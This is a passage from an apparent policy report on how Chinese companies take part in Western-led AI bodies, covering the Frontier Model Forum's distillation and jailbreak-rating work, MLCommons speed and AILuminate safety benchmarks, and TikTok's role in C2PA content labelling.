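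If a Chinese model copied an American one and kept all its safeguards, the worry about criminals would mostly disappear, but the worry about Chinese state hackers might remain. The American company would still lose just as many customers. Real cases combine all three concerns, so it is hard to say how much of the Forum's work on distillation is about safety.

Sharing signs of distillation changes the position of Chinese developers. A warning about a jailbreak can help any company with a similar model, whatever its nationality, so in principle a Chinese member would make that exchange more useful. But signs of distillation are useful only while the people doing it don't know what the American companies are looking for. A Chinese member that practised distillation could use these signs to avoid detection, and one that didn't might still come under suspicion.

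Distillation is the subject of only one of the 18 issue briefs that the Forum had published by the end of July 2026, while five deal mainly with biological risks. The balance of topics in the private exchanges is unknown. The Forum can fairly be described as a safety body that has also begun to defend its members against competitors, and its status as a trade association allows it to do both.

### Published work and the jailbreak rating framework

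The Forum has clearly reached the second level of achievement, joint output. Besides the 18 briefs, it had published five longer technical reports by July 2026. These cover topics such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities, how outside assessors should check companies' work and how to set the thresholds at which a company should take extra precautions. Chinese developers can read all of these publications without joining the Forum.

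The jailbreak rating framework is a recent example. Companies and researchers currently judge the seriousness of jailbreaks in different ways, which makes it hard to compare findings or decide what to fix first. The framework combines scores in four categories:

- capability gain
- capability scope
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery.

The first two concern what a jailbreak unlocks, and the others concern how easily someone could find and use it. A jailbreak that produces little of practical use should therefore get a lower rating than one that gives ordinary criminals a powerful hacking tool. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compared the framework to CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

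Version 1.0 of the framework for rating jailbreaks covers only those related to cyberattacks. It is still an unproven proposal, because the Frontier Model Forum has yet to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It plans to do both. The Forum is taking comments from outside experts and organisations until 21 December 2026, so a Chinese company could try to influence the next version even though it has no access to the private exchanges.

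Some of this work may move to a new body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that the three companies hope to launch the authority, which would be separate from the Forum, by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The plan is based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. If it succeeds, a company's standing in the new body could matter more than its membership of the Forum.

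The main evidence for the third level, adoption, is still the Frontier Model Forum's own statements. In May 2026 the Forum again credited shared information with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any of these improvements, so outsiders can't tell how many would have happened anyway.

### Whether members behave better than other companies

The best independent evidence about members' conduct comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

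The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or rewards people who find flaws in its AI systems. They looked only at what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores.

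Every Forum member scored well above every non-member. Amazon and Meta had the lowest scores among members, at 66.7 percent each, and IBM had the highest among non-members, at 53.3 percent. This gap does not show that the Forum improved its members' conduct.

Part of the problem is that the scoring is circular, since Forum membership itself raised a company's score. Two of the indicators are whether a company shares non-public information with other companies and whether it belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. In the detailed scores for Amazon and Anthropic, the researchers awarded both points because the companies were members of the Forum. All six members received both points.

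This explains little of the gap. Removing the two indicators from all 16 companies' published scores narrows it by only about three percentage points.

| Indicators counted | Six Forum members | Ten other companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 74.4% | 40.7% | About 34 points |
| 28, without the two on information sharing | 72.6% | 42.1% | About 30 points |

Selection is a more serious problem. The Forum asks applicants for evidence of safety work before it admits them, so its members would probably have scored well without it. The commitments also suited them better. Apple, Adobe and Salesforce had to answer for the same promises as OpenAI, although some of those promises, such as protecting the weights of a powerful model, matter much less for companies that mainly build products on top of AI. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals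 them can run the model.)

The timing makes it hard to separate the Forum's influence from the companies' earlier habits. All six members made their White House commitments in July 2023, the same month that four of them founded the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, about seven months before the study's cut-off date. Inflection AI, the only other company in the first round of signatories, scored 36.7 percent, so signing early did not guarantee a high score. But one company is not enough to show that the Forum raised its members' scores.

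The scores also measure what companies disclose more directly than what they do. A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would receive no credit. Large developers under close public scrutiny have more reason to write about their safety work, and more staff to do it. Results were uneven even among members, with Meta scoring zero on the security of model weights.

The study ended three months before the Forum announced the information-sharing agreement, so it offers no evidence about the agreement. It also didn't include a Chinese company, so it can't show how one would have compared with the members.

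A better test would follow companies over time. Researchers could score Amazon and Meta on documents from before and after they joined in May 2024, and compare any improvement with that of similar companies that did not join, such as Nvidia and IBM. To judge the information-sharing agreement, they would need private records showing when each member received a warning and when it fixed the flaw. If members fixed flaws sooner after a warning from the Forum than similar flaws without one, that would be evidence of the fourth level, measured change.

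## Chinese companies in MLCommons and other benchmarking bodies

Chinese companies have been much more involved in MLCommons than in the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum. Baidu engineers attended the 2018 meetings that led to MLCommons, and Alibaba, Huawei, Inspur and Tencent have submitted systems for testing. Nearly all of that work was about speed. People from Lenovo and a Huawei subsidiary have also joined the group behind AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, but the developers of China's best-known AI models are not known to have helped write it.

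### How competitors agree on a speed test

A company that sells AI chips or servers can usually find a measurement on which its product comes first. MLPerf makes this harder by giving every company the same task. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. For one image-recognition test in 2019, that level was 75.9 percent accuracy, according to MLPerf's *Press Releases* (2019). The inference tests measure how quickly a system runs a trained model.

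Engineers from the member companies choose the models and write the tests, so vendors help design the tests of their own products. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, a note to participants in the April 2026 round, credits a text-to-video test to a task force chaired by employees of NVIDIA and Krai. An employee of Dell chaired another task force, with help from AMD. Because the choice of model can favour one vendor's hardware, MLCommons prefers "grudging consensus" to a narrow vote, according to its *Our Five Key Principles*.

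A submission then goes through several steps:

1. The company runs the test and hands over a description of its hardware and software, the log files, and all the code that others would need to repeat the run.
2. Scripts check whether the files follow the rules.
3. The companies that submitted results examine each other's code and logs.
4. MLCommons publishes the results that pass.

Most buyers look at the "closed" division, in which all companies must use the same model. The "open" division lets companies change the model to demonstrate other ideas, as long as they document the changes.

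Competitors make good reviewers because each would lose sales if another cheated. They can also learn from each other. The supercomputer rules described in *MLPerf HPC* (2021) let a company rerun its own code during the review with training settings copied from a competitor's submission.

None of this requires much trust, because most of what a Chinese reviewer sees becomes public, whereas the Forum's channel is confidential. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes a process in which the code and logs are eventually posted on a public website, and *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes companies uploading them publicly before the review. Publication also takes most of the material outside US export controls.

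Vendors take part mainly because buyers read the results, which gives sellers publicity. Huawei (2024) announced that MLCommons had given its OceanStor A800 storage system the top score worldwide. MLCommons named no winner in its own account of that round, *New MLPerf Storage v1.0 Benchmark Results*, and a co-chair of the working group said no single design had emerged as the best. Baidu joined partly as a buyer. Wang Haifeng, who ran its AI group, said in 2018 that the benchmark would help the company compare platforms and "make better datacenter investment decisions".

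### Which Chinese companies took part

MLPerf began with meetings in February 2018 between engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley. Baidu also supported the public launch that May, five months before it joined the Partnership on AI. MLCommons was founded in December 2020 to run the benchmarks, and its founding members included Alibaba, Baidu and Inspur. eeNews Europe's *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf* also names the Chinese chip designer Horizon Robotics and the server maker Nettrix.

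The table gives the best-dated evidence for six large companies. It isn't a full list of their submissions.

| Company | Early role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | In the first inference results, November 2019; founding member, 2020 | Still a member in December 2024 |
| Baidu | At the first meetings, February 2018 | Founding member, 2020 |
| Huawei | Not a founding member | Storage results in 2024 and 2025; a member in December 2024 |
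| Inspur | In the first inference results, November 2019; founding member, 2020 | Storage results in September 2024, under the name IEIT Systems |
| Lenovo | Not a founding member | Staff took part in the safety working group, which began in November 2023 |
| Tencent | In the first inference results, November 2019 | Its model was left out of the safety results in 2025 |

The source for the December 2024 memberships is *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*, WIRED's article on the launch of AILuminate. It is unconfirmed whether any of the six still pays dues in late 2026. MLCommons has more than 125 members and offers membership to all companies "on a non-discriminatory basis", according to its *Our Members* page.

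The decline is clearer in submissions. None of the six was among the 24 organisations that submitted results to the June 2026 training round (MLCommons, 2026). Smaller Chinese companies are still joining other rounds. StorageNewsletter listed 11 newcomers to the September 2026 storage round, including the Beijing storage company XSKY and Suzhou Zishan Longlin.

MLCommons now uses Chinese models in its benchmarks. The June training round added DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and is the largest model in the training suite. In the April inference round, NVIDIA reported results on DeepSeek-R1 and on two Alibaba models, Qwen3-VL and the video generator Wan 2.2. American hardware companies compete to run Chinese models fastest, in a test that NVIDIA and Dell staff helped design. DeepSeek and Alibaba had released the models for anyone to download, so MLCommons could use them without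 either company's help.

### Huawei, Inspur and the Entity List

Huawei has taken part in an American benchmark despite being on the US Entity List. It had been on the list for more than five years when it submitted storage results in September 2024. It took part again a year later with a partner, the Jinan Institute of Supercomputing Technology. StorageNewsletter's *Huawei OceanStor A Series Storage Retains Top Spot for Performance* (2025), an edited press release, reported that Huawei's equipment came first on several measures, including performance per rack unit.

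These results seem to conflict with the terms that MLCommons published in late 2024, which barred listed companies from submitting. The 2024 results came out shortly before those terms. For the 2025 results, the Jinan institute may have been the formal submitter, or MLCommons may already have adopted its current, looser rule, which opens some projects to listed companies.

Huawei did not submit results in September 2026. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* noted that DDN, Hammerspace and Lightbits, which had also done well in the previous round, did not submit either. Politics may have played a part in Huawei's absence, but the test had also just changed, with new workloads for searching databases and storing a model's working memory, and a company that had led the previous round risked doing worse in this one.

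The storage test also suits a company that has trouble buying American chips. The 2024 version simulated the demands of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 processors, so a company could take part without owning any. A training result requires real processors, and if a Chinese company used its own, the published time would show American officials and competitors how fast they were. That may be one reason the largest Chinese companies are missing from the training round, though none is known to have given a reason.

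The Commerce Department listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list its server business, by then called IEIT Systems, until March 2025. IEIT continued to participate after its parent was listed, submitting storage results between the two listings. It is not known to have submitted any results since its own listing.

That timing is consistent with the second listing having led IEIT to leave, but doesn't prove it. Alibaba, Tencent and Lenovo are also missing from the June 2026 training round, though none of them is known to be on the Entity List. IEIT has not left American benchmarking altogether. TPC's *Who We Are* lists it as a full member of the TPC, which writes tests for database systems, alongside Chinese companies (Alibaba, Huawei, Inspur Cloud and Lenovo) and American ones (AMD, Dell, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA). Chinese companies also publish results beside American ones at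 SPEC, another consortium. SPEC (2025) lists storage tests by Nettrix, New H3C and Dell.

Chinese companies' work on speed benchmarks clearly reached the third level of achievement, adoption. They met American engineers, Baidu was there when work on the tests began, and several companies ran the tests on their own products and published the results. The fourth level, measured change, is less certain. The same hardware performed substantially better in the second training round than in the first, even after allowing for rule changes. But vendors would have improved their software anyway, and no one has measured how much of the gain came from MLPerf. Speed also doesn't make a system safer, so this success is evidence only about cooperation.

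### How AILuminate grades a model

The AILuminate benchmark tests how a chatbot responds to people who ask for something harmful. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical, such as violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. Another five are non-physical, including defamation, hate and breaches of privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. A model may explain what nerve gas is, but it fails if it helps someone make it.

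The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Some imitate a user who simply asks for something dangerous, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as pretending to be a safety researcher. Neither type of user is an expert attacker, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model resists the sophisticated jailbreaks that the Forum's members share.

MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret because a developer who had them could train a model to pass without making it safer. Developers can practise on another 12,000 prompts from the same pool, a tenth of which are public.

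Several language models do most of the judging, because having people judge every answer would be slow and hard to repeat consistently. MLCommons trained some of these evaluators on answers that people had labelled, with three people voting on each. It keeps the exact combination secret because a developer could otherwise use the evaluators as a filter and get a perfect score.

The score, *S*, is the percentage of answers that break the rules. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system, *S*<sub>ref</sub>, to get a ratio:

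*S*\* = *S* / *S*<sub>ref</sub>

MLCommons takes the two safest openly available models with under 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. The last column below shows what each grade would mean if the reference were 1 percent of answers breaking the rules, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* no higher than 0.1% | 12 or fewer |
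| Very Good | *S*\* no higher than 0.5 | 13 to 60 |
| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more | 360 or more |

MLCommons tuned the evaluators to miss as few dangerous answers as possible, so they wrongly flag a fair number of harmless ones. The same bias affects the reference system's results, so it distorts the ratio less, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a model's margin of error can still span more than one grade.

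MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the 15 systems graded in the first English results, none of which is Chinese. Two Claude models were among the four rated Very Good, GPT-4o was one of eight rated Good, and an older research model, included as a control, was the only one rated Poor. Mistral Large was rated Fair by itself and Good with its developer's output filter switched on, so the grade depends on the whole product as well as the model.

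### The Chinese-language version

MLCommons made the Chinese version with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that belongs to Singapore's government agency for digital industry. AI Verify Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons* dates their agreement to 29 May 2024. On 29 May 2025, MLCommons (2025) released trial results in Chinese and said it had worked closely with the National University of Singapore.

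Three contractors had supplied the prompts for the whole benchmark. For Chinese, they could write prompts in English and translate them into Chinese, or the reverse, using a mix of machine translation and human revision. Volunteers checked samples in all four planned languages for realism.

Translation can produce correct sentences that no real user would type. To avoid this problem in Hindi, MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 2,000 prompts with help from local social workers, psychologists and journalists. Ghosh and colleagues mention no similar project in mainland China.

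The trial covered 15 systems that their developers described as fully supporting Chinese. Three received a rating of Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. Both complete products, which may include filters, received Very Good, compared with one of the 13 models tested without filters. MLCommons hid the names because the test was still under development, so outsiders cannot tell which systems were Chinese or how they scored.

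MLCommons probably chose at least one or two Chinese companies. For each language, its policy was to give priority to the developer of greatest public interest in the country with the most speakers. It chose Mistral for French on this basis, and for Chinese the policy would favor a company in mainland China.

Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS is the only Chinese model that MLCommons names in connection with the trial, and it was left out. It met the criteria for inclusion, but MLCommons lists it among systems whose developers either prohibit benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. The same list appears with the French results. It also includes models from xAI and NVIDIA, so Chinese companies were not the only ones to opt out. NVIDIA did so even though its staff helped write the benchmark.

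In mid-2026 MLCommons still described its Chinese version as in development, while the English and French versions had public results with named models.

### Who wrote the safety test

Chinese companies could have helped write AILuminate, since its working group is open to non-members and chose the hazard categories by consensus. The paper on version 1.0 has about 100 authors, including employees of NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Intel, Qualcomm and Sony. No author lists a mainland Chinese company or university as an affiliation.

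MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives a broader list of organisations whose people have worked in the group. The list includes Lenovo and Futurewei Technologies, Huawei's research company in the United States, but not Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek or Tencent. There is no public record of what the people from Lenovo and Futurewei did. They may have drafted definitions or only listened to a few calls.

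Two Chinese-controlled companies had some contact with the writing of the test, but the developers whose models it would be most useful to measure had none that is known. By contrast, all six members of the Forum are on the list. American developers had a chance to argue about the rules before their models were graded, which Alibaba and DeepSeek apparently did not have if their models were in the Chinese trial.

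The difference matters most where the rules depend on judgement. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the team wrote the prompts and guidelines in American English, following US cultural norms, and did not hold a public consultation. One hazard category, for example, includes telling people when, where or how to vote in a civic election without adding a disclaimer. This rule makes much more sense for a chatbot used in the United States than for one used in China. A Chinese developer with a poor grade in such a category could reasonably object that it had been judged by US standards.

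The objection is weaker for the worst hazards, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, which are dangerous in any language. Chinese engineers would probably have written much the same rule about them. Keeping the prompts secret is not a good reason to exclude Chinese companies, because MLCommons says that no developer sees the official prompts in advance, and a company can debate what counts as defamation without seeing them.

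Why the big Chinese developers stayed away is less clear. MLCommons had admitted Alibaba and Huawei as members, and there is no sign that anyone kept them out of the safety group. They may have seen little commercial value in it. A good speed result helps sell servers worldwide, while an English safety grade is of little use to a company whose customers are mostly in China. There is also no clear sign that MLCommons sought them out. It worked with Singapore on Chinese-language testing, and *AILuminate Multimodal*, which covers tests that combine text with images, lists partners from India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, as well as Google and Microsoft.

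### A Chinese-led safety benchmark

Foreign companies, in turn, seem not to take part in Chinese safety benchmarking. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, runs an AI safety benchmark that it developed with a Chinese industry alliance, and no foreign company is known to have helped.

*Abandoned?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, compared CAICT's safety benchmark with other Chinese ones and found it the most regularly updated, with new results every quarter. SuperCLUE-Safety, another Chinese benchmark, had not been updated since January 2024. At the end of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine that also handle images, one of them from DeepSeek, against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads.

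Chinese developers therefore have a domestic safety test that keeps up with their new models, and less reason to spend time on MLCommons' test. But nobody can directly compare a CAICT result with an AILuminate grade. WIRED suggested that AILuminate could make direct comparisons between American and Chinese models possible, but reported that no Chinese company had used it by its launch.

### How far the safety work got

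AILuminate as a whole has reached the third level, adoption. Some American developers had tested their models with it by the launch. Governments have used it too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports a joint exercise, whose languages included Chinese, in which several countries' safety institutes ran part of AILuminate.

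The Chinese companies' participation is only certain to have reached the first level, contact, through the people from Lenovo and Futurewei. The working group jointly produced the benchmark, but no part of it is known to have come from either company. No Chinese developer is known to have changed a model because of a grade.

Researchers would find it difficult to measure change even for the American developers. Most of the grades are relative to a reference, so a model that becomes safer can keep its grade or even drop to a lower one if the reference improves faster. Researchers would have to compare the raw percentage of bad answers from successive models on the same version of the test. To do that for a Chinese developer, they would first need MLCommons to publish the names.

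## TikTok and ByteDance in synthetic media and election initiatives

TikTok has worked with Western-led groups on labelling AI-generated images and videos since 2023. In July 2026 it joined the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials. No other company with a Chinese parent is known to have held such a senior position in a body concerned with AI safety, though whether TikTok's involvement counts as Chinese participation is debatable. When researchers and journalists tested TikTok in 2025 and 2026, at least half of the AI-generated material they checked had no label.

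### Whether TikTok counts as Chinese

Beijing-based ByteDance controls TikTok's business outside the United States. TikTok has its own chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, and its main offices are in Singapore and Los Angeles. It does not operate in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a sister app, Douyin. Separate management gives TikTok some independence, but its business outside the United States still counts as Chinese because ByteDance controls it.

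TikTok's American business probably no longer counts as part of a Chinese company. ByteDance completed the transfer of the business to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, on 22 January 2026, a day before a US ban was due to begin, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). TechInformed, citing an internal memo, reported that ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, affiliates of its existing investors took 30.1 percent, and new investors took 50 percent. The new investors include Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, which hold 15 percent each.

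A seven-member board oversees the venture, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026). ByteDance offered an independent board and American data storage in 2023, under a plan called Project Texas. According to Fortune (2026), the main difference this time is that ByteDance also gave up most of the ownership.

"TikTok" has therefore meant two separately owned businesses since January 2026, and public announcements seldom specify which one they mean. The joint venture makes some official filings itself, such as TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), but no public document identifies the legal entity that joined C2PA or any of the other initiatives. TikTok signed all its agreements before 2026 as a ByteDance company. The steering committee seat came later, and the announcement quoted a member of TikTok's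 global public policy team (C2PA, 2026). This is weak evidence that the business ByteDance still controls took the seat.

Which company signed C2PA's membership agreement affects who has to follow C2PA's rules. The agreement uses a template from the Joint Development Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts standards projects, and treats a company and its affiliates as one member. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Control means holding more than 50 percent of the voting stock or decision-making authority. If a ByteDance-controlled company signed, the membership also covers ByteDance and its AI developers, but probably not the American joint venture. If the joint venture signed, the membership probably doesn't cover ByteDance.

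ByteDance's AI developers may therefore have a right to attend C2PA's working groups without joining separately. There is no public evidence that they have done so, or that they have joined C2PA or the Partnership on AI in their own name. This gap matters because ByteDance makes the video generator Seedance, and Content Credentials for AI-generated videos have to start with the generator.

### What TikTok joined and what it promised

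Most of TikTok's commitments required little of it.

| Date | Initiative | TikTok's role | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | EU disinformation code | Signatory | Act against disinformation and report on the results |
| February 2023 | Partnership on AI's synthetic media framework | Supporter | Join discussions and supply a case example each year |
| February 2024 | Munich accord on AI and elections | Signatory | Make voluntary efforts against deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections |
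| May 2024 | C2PA | General Member | Pay dues and follow the membership rules |
| May 2024 | Content Authenticity Initiative | Member | Support wider use of Content Credentials |
| November 2025 | Partnership on AI | Sponsor, with places on two steering committees | Give money and take part in research |
| July 2026 | C2PA | Steering Member | Pay higher dues and help run the coalition |

Unlike the other initiatives, the EU code has government backing. It began as a voluntary agreement, but the EU has since made it part of the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that regulators use the code as a benchmark for compliance with that law. One of the code's commitments is for signatories to proactively detect malicious AI-generated content and warn their users about it.

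The Partnership on AI's framework is purely advisory. It recommends that platforms tell users when they confidently detect synthetic content, publish a policy on such content, and respond promptly to harmful material by labelling it, showing it to fewer people or removing it. *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the Partnership's summary of TikTok's case study, describes a switch that creators can use to declare that AI generated or significantly edited a post. TikTok found it hard to decide when to require disclosure. The framework's examples of harmful uses helped, and TikTok also drew on its advice about telling viewers that content is synthetic.

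In *From Principles to Practices*, a review of 11 case studies for the Partnership, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) quote TikTok as saying that metadata or watermarks from the companies that build AI generators would "greatly benefit" its labelling. The dating app Bumble made a similar point. TikTok's request was reasonable, but it also applied to its parent, ByteDance, which builds generators too.

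The Munich accord called for the least continuing involvement and created no organisation for signatories to join. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* describes it as a pledge with some of the world's largest technology companies. Twenty companies signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to work on provenance and detection tools, respond appropriately to deceptive election content and be open about their policies, but did not promise to remove all such content.

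TikTok has continued to work on election safety since then. In November 2026, it launched a tool that helps politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The accord concerned the 2024 elections, so it was probably not the main reason for the tool. TikTok has not published figures on the tool's accuracy.

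TikTok's relationship with C2PA is closer. In *A step closer to social media consumers*, the Content Authenticity Initiative called TikTok the first major social media platform to support the C2PA standard. Adobe founded the Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials and offers free software for using them. C2PA writes the specification.

Version 5.0.1 of C2PA's agreement sets annual dues of $5,000 for a General Member and $27,000 for a Steering Member, in addition to separate membership of the Linux Foundation. General Members can take part in every working group. Steering Members also govern the coalition, usually by consensus. If they can't agree, a decision needs votes from three quarters of the Steering Members who attend regularly, with one vote per member. The same majority can expel TikTok or return it to general membership.

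Members do not have to release products that use the standard. They may not publish internal discussions without approval, but what they share is non-confidential under the agreement. Having TikTok as a member is therefore much less risky for the other members than having a Chinese developer would be for members of the Frontier Model Forum.

According to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), TikTok announced its new C2PA seat on 10 July 2026. C2PA announced it 17 days later. Neither announcement identified any part of the specification that TikTok had written. C2PA's chair, Clement Wolf, instead valued TikTok's experience of using Content Credentials on a very large platform.

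TikTok went from supporting the Partnership on AI to sponsoring it. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced that the company would also join two steering committees, on AI in business and on AI and human connection. TikTok did not disclose how much it was paying. It is not on the 2026 partner list, which suggests that sponsorship did not make it a full partner, as Baidu once was.

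### How Content Credentials work and where they get lost

A Content Credential is a signed record inside a file. Suppose someone makes a video with an AI generator and posts it on TikTok, and a viewer then downloads it and uploads it to Instagram:

1. The generator writes facts about the video into its metadata, such as the company that issued the record and the use of generative AI.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the video changes, and signs the hash and the facts with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed.
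3. TikTok reads the record during the upload and can label the post as AI-generated.
4. TikTok compresses the video into new files for different phones and internet speeds. The original hash no longer matches, and the record disappears unless TikTok keeps its contents and signs a new one.
5. The viewer downloads one of the new files. If it has no record, Instagram can't use Content Credentials to identify the video.

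The metadata can also be lost before the video reaches TikTok if someone screen-records the video, edits it in a program that drops metadata, or deliberately deletes the metadata. The signature reveals changes to a record but can't prevent the whole record from being removed, so a video without Content Credentials may be real or synthetic.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of whether platforms keep Content Credentials on uploaded videos. The newspaper made a video with Sora, OpenAI's generator, checked that it had the credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms, including TikTok, using the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

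TikTok had promised to attach Content Credentials that would stay on content after a download. Its later statements applied this to AI content made on TikTok, so removing the credentials from a Sora video may not have broken the promise. But viewers still could not check the downloaded video's origin, which the standard is meant to let them do.

In November 2025 TikTok responded to the loss of metadata by testing invisible watermarks, which hide a signal in the images themselves that can survive compression and some editing. TikTok planned to add them to videos from its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. It could then recognise a video even if someone removed the metadata and reposted it.

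Only TikTok can read these watermarks. It argues that this secrecy makes them harder to remove, which is probably true. But it also means that other platforms, such as Instagram, cannot use them, even though they are the signal most likely to survive when a video is moved between platforms.

A public checker that TikTok launched in November 2026 partly solves this problem. In *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*, Hutchinson (2026) reported that anyone, even without a TikTok account, can upload an image or video to see whether someone made or edited it with TikTok's AI tools. In *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*, Chen (2026) reported that the checker also recognises marks from ByteDance's other apps. If so, at least some ByteDance products mark their output, though a company can do that without belonging to C2PA. The checker doesn't identify content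 from other companies' generators.

### How much AI content TikTok labels

TikTok says it had labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated by July 2026, up from 1.3 billion in November 2025, an average increase of more than 7 million a day. Outside testers have looked at how much AI content goes unlabelled. They include AI Forensics, the research group that published the study by Stanusch and colleagues, and Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception.

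| Testers and date | Method | Result for TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | Examined the top search results for 13 hashtags in Germany, Poland and Spain | About half of the AI content had a label |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | Uploaded one Sora video to eight platforms | No label |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Published 516 AI posts on five platforms | Labels only on content from TikTok's own tool |
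| Indicator, March 2026 | Posted more than 200 AI images and videos on the same platforms | Labels on about one third |

Stanusch and colleagues' study best shows what users see, because it examined real posts. The researchers collected TikTok's top results on two days in June and found AI-generated imagery in about a quarter of them. Two people judged each post without seeing its labels or hashtags. After practising on a first sample, they disagreed on about 4 percent of posts and settled those cases by discussion.

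More than 80 percent of the AI content in the study looked photographic. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI content, so its rules probably applied to most of the unlabelled posts. The researchers praised the design of TikTok's official label, which was visible in the app and the web version. They criticised TikTok for also accepting a hashtag or a note in the description, which users may have to open to see.

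The study covered only a few topics and days, and the researchers chose some hashtags because AI images on those subjects had already spread widely. About 31 percent of the TikTok results were duplicates. The finding that half the AI content had labels is therefore not an estimate for TikTok as a whole.

Indicator's audits tested how well the platforms recognise AI content uploaded to them. In the first audit, the five platforms labelled 169 of the 516 posts, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best with 55 percent, and Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. The companies did not dispute the findings, and those that responded said their labelling would improve.

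Indicator's second audit used content from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and TikTok labelled about a third of it. TikTok had probably become better at recognising material from other companies' generators since October, but it may have detected more only because more of the files carried C2PA metadata. The two audits used different files, and Google had started adding the metadata more consistently.

The low shares in these tests are consistent with TikTok's figure of 3 billion, which counts only the videos it labelled. TikTok has not published an estimate of how many AI videos it missed. If it had labelled half of all AI videos, another 3 billion would have no label, and if it had labelled a third, 6 billion would have none. These numbers only illustrate how little one can infer about coverage from the total, because none of the tests covered a representative sample of TikTok.

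The 3 billion total combines labels that creators added themselves with those that came from Content Credentials and invisible watermarks, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026). TikTok has not published separate numbers, so the share that depends on C2PA's standard could be large or very small. An annual count for each method, with an independent estimate of how many AI videos had no label, would be much more useful than a growing total.

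### Membership and the law

The Western-led groups probably influenced some of TikTok's labelling. Its rule on realistic AI content took effect in April 2023, two months after the Partnership launched its framework and four months before the main duties of the Digital Services Act began to apply to TikTok. In its case study, TikTok also credits the framework with helping it write the policy. But TikTok was writing as a supporter of the framework, and it might have adopted a similar rule anyway as AI-generated videos became more common.

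ByteDance already had to consider labelling under Chinese law before TikTok endorsed the Partnership's framework. Rules in force since January 2023 required companies offering certain AI services in China to label realistic synthetic content. How much of its labelling work ByteDance shared with TikTok is not public.

China extended these duties in September 2025. Providers of AI generators must now put hidden labels in file metadata and, in many cases, add visible ones. Platforms must check the metadata for these labels and warn users if they find one, if the person posting declares that AI was used, or if their own systems detect signs of AI. This closely resembles TikTok's combination of Content Credentials, creators' labels and detection.

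The rules apply to Douyin and not directly to TikTok, but ByteDance owns both and could reuse the engineering. The rules can't explain why TikTok began reading Content Credentials, a step it had already announced in May 2024. They may help explain why TikTok kept investing in labels. They also give ByteDance's model developers a legal reason to mark their output even if they don't join a Western-led body.

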